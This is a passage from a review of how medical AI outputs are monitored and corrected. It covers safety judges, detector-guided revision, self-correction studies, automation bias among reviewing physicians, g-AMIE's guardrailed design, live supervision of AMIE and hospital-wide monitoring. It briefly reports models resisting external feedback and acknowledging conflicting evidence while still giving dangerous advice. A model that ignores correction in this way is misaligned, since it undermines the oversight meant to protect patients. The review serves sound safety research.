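| Full system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Without the safety judge | 98.0% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| Without the hallucination judge | 58.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Without screening and instructions | 39.0% | 0% | 61.0% |

Without the hallucination judge, the system blocked only 1% of answers, although 42% had a hallucination score of 3 or more. At least 41% of answers would therefore have reached patients with a score the full system rejects. Removing the screening and instructions had the largest effect, but that version also blocked 61% of answers without trying to revise any, so the comparison overstates the screening's contribution.

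The full system seldom used its revision loop, revising at most 1.1% of answers on any benchmark (about five of the 450 on MedSafetyBench). On PatientSafeBench it blocked six answers but recorded only one as needing revision, even though it is designed to make three attempts before blocking. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about preventing bad answers than about correcting them.

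### Revising summaries from detector feedback

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested revision more directly and had clinicians count the errors. Their models turned doctors' accounts of hospital stays into plain-language summaries for patients. A detector marked suspect passages in each summary, and the model then had to correct or remove whatever the source did not support, keep what was accurate and add missing important facts. These steps repeated until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a fixed limit.

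One detector, MedCAT, links medical terms in the summary and the source to standard vocabularies. The other is a language model with a prompt based on guidelines for labelling errors. For the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, two clinicians labelled each summary without knowing which system had written it, and their disagreements were adjudicated.

| Version | Hallucinations | Contradictions of the source | Unsupported medication details |
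|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 29 | 8 | 1 |
| Revised without a detector | 31 | 2 | 6 |
| Revised with MedCAT | 25 | 1 | 3 |
| Revised with the language model detector | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Model trained on revisions | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Model trained on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 7 | 8 |

The first column includes other errors, such as invented diagnoses. Revising without a detector removed most of the contradictions but added unsupported medication details, so the total rose slightly. The request to add missing facts may have encouraged these additions. With the language model detector, the total fell by 24%, and the clinicians rated the summaries as more relevant and easier to read.

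The researchers then used the revisions to train the model. They paired each first draft with its revision and used *direct preference optimization*, a training method that learns from such pairs, to make the model more likely to write text like the revision. This needed no human labels. The trained model made 48% fewer hallucinations than the original and wrote each summary in one pass, so patients or doctors would not have to wait for a revision.

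However, the number of contradictions, such as the wrong apixaban dose, stayed at eight after training. Training on summaries written by clinicians almost doubled the total. A likely reason is that clinicians use information from outside the account the model sees, which teaches the model to add details it cannot support.

The numbers are small, and the main results show the best version of each method, which somewhat overstates how well the methods work. Training reduced hallucinations from 26 to 13 in one smaller model and from 15 to 13 in another, but only one clinician labelled those summaries.

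### Acknowledging a problem without acting on it

*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7, resist external feedback, and that changing how they sample their answers helped only modestly. In *CCTU* (2026), which tests how models use software tools under complex constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors after detailed feedback. The other models corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

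A model can also mention a problem and still give the same bad advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this with six invented conversations on topics such as health, finance and software security. Each had four turns, and at every turn a search program added documents to those the model could already see. The researchers had planted false claims in 30% of the documents.

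In one conversation, the user first asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. In the third message, the user points out that some documents call high doses safe while others warn of kidney damage, and asks which are right. In the fourth, the user asks what daily dose to take. The researchers checked whether the third answer acknowledged the conflict, and used a language model to judge whether the fourth gave dangerous advice.

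| Model | Acknowledged the conflict | Final advice judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 67% |

Within each model, acknowledging that the evidence conflicted made almost no difference to how dangerous the final advice was. Asking the models to express uncertainty when the evidence conflicted made them acknowledge the conflict far more often, but did not reliably make their advice safer. For Qwen2.5 7B, acknowledgements rose to 87% and dangerous advice fell from 67% to 35%. For Llama 3 8B, acknowledgements rose to 92%, but dangerous advice also rose, from 39% to 47%.

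The judge's danger rates are much too high because it often mistook a discussion of risks for a recommendation to take them. In a sample that people also labelled, it rated 41% of the answers dangerous, compared with 15% for the human annotators. For Qwen2.5 7B, the annotators found dangerous advice in 15% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 8% with the request to express uncertainty. Their labels still support the main finding. For each of the four models, the share of dangerous advice differed by at most about two percentage points between conversations with and without an acknowledgement.

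Yu and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 models gave dangerous advice more often, up to 94% of the time for the 32B version. But a different judge rated that version and exaggerated danger even more, so the judge may account for part of the rise. The study also measured acknowledgement crudely, by matching keywords, and "however" accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches.

The study used old, mostly small models and tested conflicting documents rather than criticism from a monitor, but it still shows one way a correction loop can fail. If a monitor objects to a dose and the revision keeps the dose but adds "sources differ on the appropriate dose", a judge may mistake the added sentence for a correction, so the second check should test the recommendation itself.

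### Self-correction without outside feedback

The simplest form of correction asks the model to review its own answer, without a detector, documents or any other new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on this method. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, but a hospital using the model would not normally have the correct answers to check against.

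Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a formula for when a revision step helps:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

Revision improves accuracy only if c is more than p/(1 − p) times γ (gamma), where p is the share of outputs that are correct before revision, c is the share of wrong outputs that revision corrects, and γ is the share of correct outputs that it makes wrong. If 95% of outputs are correct before revision, c must be more than 19 times γ, and at 98% it must be more than 49 times γ.

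The formula shows why an alarm should come before a revision. Take the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty, and a monitor that flags 180 of these and 490 sound ones. Suppose a revision corrects 60% of faulty outputs and spoils 5% of sound ones:

| Outputs revised | Errors corrected | Sound outputs spoiled | Faulty outputs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 120 | 490 | 570 |
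| Only the 670 flagged | 108 | about 25 | about 117 |

Revising everything nearly triples the number of faulty outputs, while revising only the flagged ones reduces it by about 40%. The calculation assumes that revision works equally well on flagged and unflagged outputs. Flagged errors may be easier to fix, but revision may also be more likely to introduce errors into correct outputs that look suspicious.

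Later tests show that self-correction works for some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini Pro. Self-correction helped most with logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

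Results were less consistent on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed another 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro changed far fewer answers on the same questions, and its accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports tests of self-correction with 29 open-weight models. Self-correction lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions and 10 of 28 on school mathematics. Zhang also trained a program to decide from the first answer whether a revision was worthwhile. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised everything and 86.0% when the program decided. In another test, revising everything would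 have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the program it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

Self-correction helped little on medical questions. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) let GPT-4o review its answers up to ten times. Its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on US licensing questions but fell from 70.8% to 69.0% on questions about research abstracts. Accuracy did not improve steadily with more rounds. On each set of questions, the model accepted more than 85% of its first answers unchanged.

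Better models may find their remaining errors harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on mathematics problems, while a more accurate DeepSeek model corrected 16.7%, though that was only about five of roughly 30 errors. The results got worse when the models were told where their errors were, whereas marking suspect passages helped with the clinical summaries. One possible reason is that a summariser can check a marked passage against the source, while a model solving a mathematics problem has only its own reasoning to check against.

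### Delay, new errors and lost answers

*CareGuardAI* took 13.8 seconds per question on average, although it almost never revised an answer. Each revision adds another round of writing and scoring, so the patients with the hardest questions wait longest. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that for models that already reason at length before answering, extra self-correction took a lot of time and brought limited gains.

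Editing can also damage parts of a document that were correct. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, such as accounting and crystallography. The models carried out an edit and then reversed it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After two steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 94% and 97% for similarity to the original. After 20 steps, they had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Four OpenAI models did slightly worse when given basic tools for reading and editing files.

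These edits were much larger than correcting a dose; one split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. But even to correct one number, a model that regenerates a whole discharge summary has to reproduce everything else. It is safer to have the model rewrite only the flagged sentence and have ordinary software insert it into the otherwise unchanged summary. The monitor then has to check the whole summary again, because the wrong dose may also appear in the instructions to the patient.

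Correction can also remove useful information. *CareGuardAI* acknowledges that its system may refer low-risk questions to professionals unnecessarily. In its example of the pregnant woman who asks about aspirin, GPT-4o-mini's original answer told her to consult her healthcare provider. It also said that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin to women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and that regular or high doses are usually not advised. The safety judge gave this answer a 4. Apart from the referral, the approved answer says only that aspirin is sometimes used and can pose risks, so a woman at risk of pre-eclampsia would not learn from it why aspirin might be worth discussing.

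## Human review of model outputs

When automatic correction fails, the output usually goes to a person. Some hospitals involve a person from the start. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, for instance by drafting replies to patients. A clinician who checks these drafts before sending them is a runtime monitor and, like an automated monitor, has a sensitivity and a false alarm rate. Researchers can measure the sensitivity by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many the clinician corrects.

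### Most physicians missed each planted error

Biro and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained an error:

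- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only five noticed the error in the reply about the child, although the child had textbook signs of the condition.

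Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that takes edits as a sign of careful review would therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. The physicians' opinions were no more reliable, since 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

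The earlier example assumed that doctors catch 70% of errors, and there the automatic monitor did harm once doctors stopped reading unflagged text. If doctors catch only a third of the 200 errors, about 133 reach patients without the monitor. With it, at most 80 do, even if nobody reads the unflagged text, as long as doctors correct everything the monitor flags.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept automated advice without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human reviewers to language models that audit software, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a pharmacist changes a correct apixaban dose because the software recommends another. In an *error of omission*, the person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. This is different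 from an omission in a summary, which a reviewer may also overlook.

Automation bias is partly a problem of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military that explained the bias by how people divide their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. In hospital software, a reviewer may need several minutes to correct a draft but only one click to approve it.

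Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unchanged, while the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

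Three other physicians, who did not know each participant's group, scored the possible diagnoses listed in each answer, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

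The 73.3% score understates the effect of each piece of bad advice because it also covers the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians scored 84.9% on those, as the other group did, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger still among those who read the flawed recommendations.

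Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, however. The physicians with flawed advice also lacked the useful advice that the others received in those three cases. Some of them may have recognised the advice as wrong, ignored it and done no better than they would have alone. The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but it can't show how much worse it is than no advice because every group had access to ChatGPT.

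### What the simulations leave out

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in most real use, affecting 22% of the drafts in Biro's test and half of the cases for one group in Qazi's. The error rate would make little difference to the sensitivity of a program with a fixed threshold, because the program treats every draft the same way. But reviewers get used to drafts that need no correction. Biro and colleagues suspected that the large majority of sound drafts had dulled the physicians' attention even in their short test. In a clinic where one draft in 50 is faulty, their sensitivity could be lower than 33%.

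Physicians might catch more errors in practice than in a simulation, where they do not know the patient and nobody comes to harm if they miss something. A doctor who has treated a child's diabetes for years would read a message about the child's vomiting differently. But physicians in practice also face interruptions and have patients waiting, which could make them miss more. The researchers chose only four errors, and a different four might have given quite a different average.

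Two pathology experiments give some idea of what happens when people review errors that the software itself made. In both, the software assessed tissue images rather than writing text. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). By the study's strict definition, pathologists harmed a diagnosis by adopting the AI's error in 12 readings, about a tenth of those in which the AI was wrong and 0.2% of the total.

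In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, and then saw the AI's estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the change corrected a mistake, but in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

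These rates are much lower than Biro's, but the tasks and denominators differ. Unlike a pathologist who already has an opinion to compare with the AI's, a physician reading a drafted reply may never form one. The pathology rates are also shares of all readings, while Biro's 66.6% is a share of faulty drafts only, so comparing them requires knowing how common errors are. If 2% of drafted replies were faulty and physicians missed two-thirds of these, about 13 in every 1,000 replies would go out with an error.

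A hospital can measure its own reviewers' sensitivity during ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. In a drill, software could occasionally add a faulty draft to the queue and stop it from reaching the patient if the reviewer approves it. About 100 planted errors would allow the hospital to estimate a sensitivity of 33% to within roughly 9 percentage points. A team of ten reviewers who each saw one planted error a week would reach that number in ten weeks.

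### Deciding before seeing the advice

Amoei and colleagues' advice that clinicians judge a case before seeing the model's answer should also help reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* calls such measures *cognitive forcing functions* and reports that they reduce over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, and that physicians deferred especially strongly when the model's explanation came first.

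Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the physician may affect the physician's deference more than the final result. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using AI made better diagnoses than colleagues with conventional resources, whichever opinion came first. But the trial did not show that physician and AI together did better than the AI alone, which would be the main reason to keep both.

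Explanations are a less reliable remedy. In another experiment that *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. For the apixaban summary, this suggests showing the pharmacist the drafted dose next to the entry in the medication list, rather than a paragraph justifying 5 mg, which might only make the wrong dose more convincing.

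Having doctors decide before they see the AI's output works for a diagnosis, which they can write down in a few words, but it makes little sense for a long document. A physician who had already written a discharge summary would not need the AI's draft.

### g-AMIE: the model asks, the physician decides

Another approach is to limit what the model may do by itself and send only the risky part to a physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. The "g" stands for "guardrailed". It works in four steps:

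1. **Take the history.** The chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it keeps to itself, and asks further questions to choose between them. At the end it summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it.
2. **Withhold advice.** Before each reply goes out, a second program checks it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to this patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn.
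3. **Draft.** A third program writes a clinical note with an assessment and a plan, as well as a message to the patient.
4. **Review.** A physician opens the transcript, the note and the message side by side, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician need not be present during the chat and can review the model's output hours later, because nothing that counts as advice should reach the patient before that review.

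The researchers tested the system on 60 invented cases, which actors played in text chats. Two groups of clinicians handled the same cases and, like the system, were barred from giving advice. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians. The other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who in many places already work under a physician's supervision. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who or what had written them. Independent physicians then assessed the results, and an automatic rater compared the diagnoses with the correct ones.

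| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Independent physicians rated the reviewed result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison favours the model because the doctors had no training in holding back or in consulting by text. Doctors normally learn to talk through possible diagnoses while taking a history. One doctor told an actor playing a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood work was on order, before any reviewer had approved it. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the figures to judge how well clinicians do their ordinary jobs.

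It was also unclear what counted as advice. A single evaluator judged each chat, and found no advice that was definitely individual in any of g-AMIE's. The doubtful 10% included remarks such as a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. When three people labelled earlier AMIE chats for advice, they agreed on only 80% of the turns.

### What the reviewers' edits achieved

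The researchers kept each note from before and after the review, so they could see what the reviewing physicians contributed. The edits improved the diagnoses in about 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and in 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

As with automatic revision, an editor has more room to worsen a good draft than to improve it. Vedadi and colleagues point out that regression towards the mean may also contribute when very good drafts get worse after editing.

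The reviewers' edits to the note improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up but tended to weaken its choice of tests, one of its strengths. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had got wrong or made up. In one case, g-AMIE had missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer with the transcript on the same screen can check such a detail in seconds. The reviewers did less well at judging whether the diagnosis should change.

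The independent physicians may also have been wrong. They considered the message to the patient inappropriately edited in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, but the reviewers saw clinically significant reasons for many of their own changes. Some reviewers edited with billing or the next doctor in mind, which the independent physicians had no reason to reward. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not contact the patient to resolve doubts.

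Physician review is worth keeping even though it did not raise average quality. Its main value may be in stopping rare dangerous messages, and 60 cases are too few to show how often that happens. It also keeps a licensed physician responsible for the decision. But the results are a reason not to assume that a physician's approval makes the output better.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a case from either group of clinicians, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Across all groups, reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the sections. Reviewers interviewed afterwards preferred g-AMIE's cases to the others but described reviewing and editing as hard work.

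In real clinics too, editing AI drafts can take as much time as the drafts save. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that AI drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' workload and sometimes add to it, according to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*. A hospital under pressure to save time may ask its clinicians to review faster, which is likely to make them miss more errors.

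### Watching every chat in a real clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their doctor, so a physician had to watch for problems during the chat itself.

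Seven physicians shared this work. For each chat, one of them followed the patient's screen over a video call, with camera and microphone off. The study's rules told them to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- They had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant emotional distress.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
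- The patient asked to end the session.

Straight after the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors never stopped a chat, but in three cases they added something during or after it. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

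### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

A run of 100 chats without a stop is good news, but the stop rate could still be high enough to be worrying on a larger scale. If each chat independently has a probability p of leading to a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| True share of chats that would lead to a stop | Chance of no stops in 100 chats |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
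| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The study makes a rate of 5% very unlikely, but a rate of 1% would have produced the same result more than a third of the time. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of this result falls to 5%. Here that is about 3%, which can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of chats. A service with 10,000 chats a year could therefore have up to 300 that call for a stop. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 chats in a row with none that call for a stop.

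The 3% upper limit applies to stopped chats, and a supervisor has to notice a danger before stopping a chat. If supervisors noticed only a third of the dangerous situations, as Biro's physicians did with faulty drafts, the upper limit for dangerous chats would be about 9%. Supervisors watching one live conversation for danger are probably more alert than physicians going through 18 drafts, but their sensitivity is unknown because nobody planted dangerous replies in the AMIE chats.

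The number of stops also depends on how the supervisors read the rules. They knew they could correct mistakes minutes later, which gave them a reason to let a chat continue. A stricter supervisor might have counted the possible emergency as potential clinical harm. If all three remarks count as interventions, the rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

The criteria for stopping a chat covered danger during the chat, not whether AMIE was right. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. The list missed it for the other ten, and none of their chats was stopped. This was not necessarily a failure, because each patient was about to see a doctor, but the absence of stops does not show that AMIE made no errors.

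The result applies to fairly low-risk patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded people with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. Two patients dropped out mid-chat because they turned out to belong to these excluded groups, which the recorded reason for their appointment had not shown. Participants also knew that a physician was watching, so they may have been less inclined to argue with the chatbot or test its limits. No patient needed an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would have sent one there in time.

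Live supervision protected the patients in the study, but it occupies a physician for the whole chat, so it saves no medical work. Brodeur and colleagues describe it as resource-intensive. The study also included a less demanding check, in which the doctor at the appointment received the transcript in advance. But in 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they said they had had no chance to read the transcript or summary.

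### A warning light for doubtful advice

A monitor might help physicians decide where to look when they can't check everything with equal care. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) tested this idea in a trial. As in the earlier experiment, physicians trained in AI use assessed six written cases and could consult a model's recommendations, this time from GPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

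Half of the 72 physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, the same figure in every case, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. The second was specific to the case: a numerical rating of the recommendation and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

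- **Red:** the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- **Orange:** the average is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** the average is 100%.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An effect near the bottom of the interval might not justify running three extra models, while one near the top would be large. The figure can't be compared with the 14 points that physicians lost to bad advice in the earlier trial, because the two trials used different participants and models, and the trial of the cues had no group with error-free advice.

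The trial also cannot show which of the two cues helped, because every physician received either both or neither. Any combination of effects that adds up to 7.6 points fits the result. The traffic light may have produced the whole improvement by directing attention to the flawed recommendations. Or the accuracy figure may have made the physicians more careful in every case, and they would have done just as well without the light. The cues might also work only together, since the accuracy figure sets the boundary between red and orange and gives the physician something to compare the rating with.

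This matters to a hospital because the cues differ so much in cost. Displaying a fixed accuracy figure costs almost nothing, while a traffic light requires three models to rate every recommendation and someone to keep checking that the ratings are reliable.

To separate the effects of the two cues, a trial would need four groups: one with neither cue, one with only the accuracy figure, one with only the light, and one with both. It would also need more than 72 physicians. If each cue adds 3.8 points, half of the total, a trial of that size would again have a margin of error of about 6 points for each cue, so it could not distinguish either effect from zero. Narrowing the margin to 3.8 points would take nearly 200 physicians, and testing whether the cues strengthen each other would take more.

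Separate scores for the flawed and the sound recommendations would also help, because a cue that made physicians distrust every recommendation could raise their scores on the three flawed cases and lower them on the three sound ones. That cue could do more harm than good in practice, where most recommendations are sound.

The light may also work less well on errors the model makes itself. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. When GPT-5.1 makes a mistake, it also helps rate the resulting recommendation, and the other two raters may share the mistake. All three could then be fully confident in a wrong recommendation, and the physician would see a green light.

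## Monitoring a whole deployment over time and repairing the system

A pharmacist who corrects a wrong apixaban dose protects one patient. If the hospital also counts such corrections every week, it can see whether wrong doses are becoming more common, look for the cause and repair the system.

According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals in 2024 monitored their AI tools after installing them, and most of these did not check continuously for changes. In an interview for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, the chief medical informatics officer of a large academic centre recalled a time when nobody monitored anything, before a rule required each tool to be checked at least once a year.

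### Stanford's framework ties each measure to an action

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. It covers three things:

- **System integrity:** whether the software runs without errors, and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have disrupted it.
- **Performance:** whether the outputs stay accurate as medical practice changes.
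- **Impact:** whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients.

A monitoring plan names the measures, when someone reviews them, who has to act when they change, and what that person should do. For the tool that drafts discharge summaries, a hypothetical plan might include:

| | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Drafts written without access to the medication list | Daily | IT team | Switch the tool off until the connection works |
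| Performance | Wrong doses in a random sample of 200 summaries | Weekly | Chief pharmacist | Look for a common cause, and remove doses from the drafts until someone finds it |
| Impact | Share of drafts that doctors use | Monthly | Medical director | Ask doctors why they ignore the drafts, and withdraw the tool if they don't need it |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests further signals for hospitals, including IT tickets, near-miss reports and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the AI. It recommends extra reviews after incidents and software updates.

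A tool can perform well and still have little impact. One Stanford program searches patient records for people who may need inpatient hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred. There may be good reasons for this, such as a patient's wish to go home, but a hospital that measured only accuracy would not notice the low referral rate or look into its causes.

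There is little evidence that such frameworks work. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, but few of these monitored a tool in live use. They conclude that monitoring leads to action more readily when the hospital has already decided how to respond to problems.

### ChatEHR: monitoring a tool with no fixed task

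The hospice program is part of ChatEHR, Stanford's system for using language models with a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven such programs, each of which performs a fixed task, and a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient. Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. By July 2026 there were more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

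A fixed task is fairly easy to monitor. For each of the seven programs, the team builds a set of test cases with answers from clinicians and reruns them whenever the underlying model changes. It also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' records to check that the software still retrieves the right data.

For the chat, no one could write the test cases in advance. The team had used MedHELM, a collection of 37 benchmarks built around 121 medical tasks, to help choose its models. But the clinicians' questions fell into 849 groups, and only ten of the twenty most common matched a task in MedHELM. A benchmark score also doesn't measure how often the model errs on the records and questions clinicians give it.

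The team therefore sorted the logs by task and checked the most common one, writing summaries, for errors. A 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025 contained 719 summaries. In an adapted version of VeriFact, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each passage of a summary with up to 200 passages from the record. It found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record) per summary. Half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind.

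If the sample is representative, clinicians received about 7,200 summaries in those twelve weeks, containing nearly 17,000 unsupported statements. Some of these are probably false alarms. As with the original VeriFact, the total is likely to be more reliable than the split between the two kinds. The count also excludes omissions.

Even an inexact count can still be used to detect a change, as long as the method stays the same. In the pilot two months earlier, the same method had found 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies per summary, so the summaries did not obviously get worse with the wider release. People who read the pilot errors found mostly mistakes in the order of events, numbers, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. Engineers can use such a list to decide what to repair.

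### Drift

*Drift* is a gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour after release. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three changes in the data that can make a medical model less accurate:

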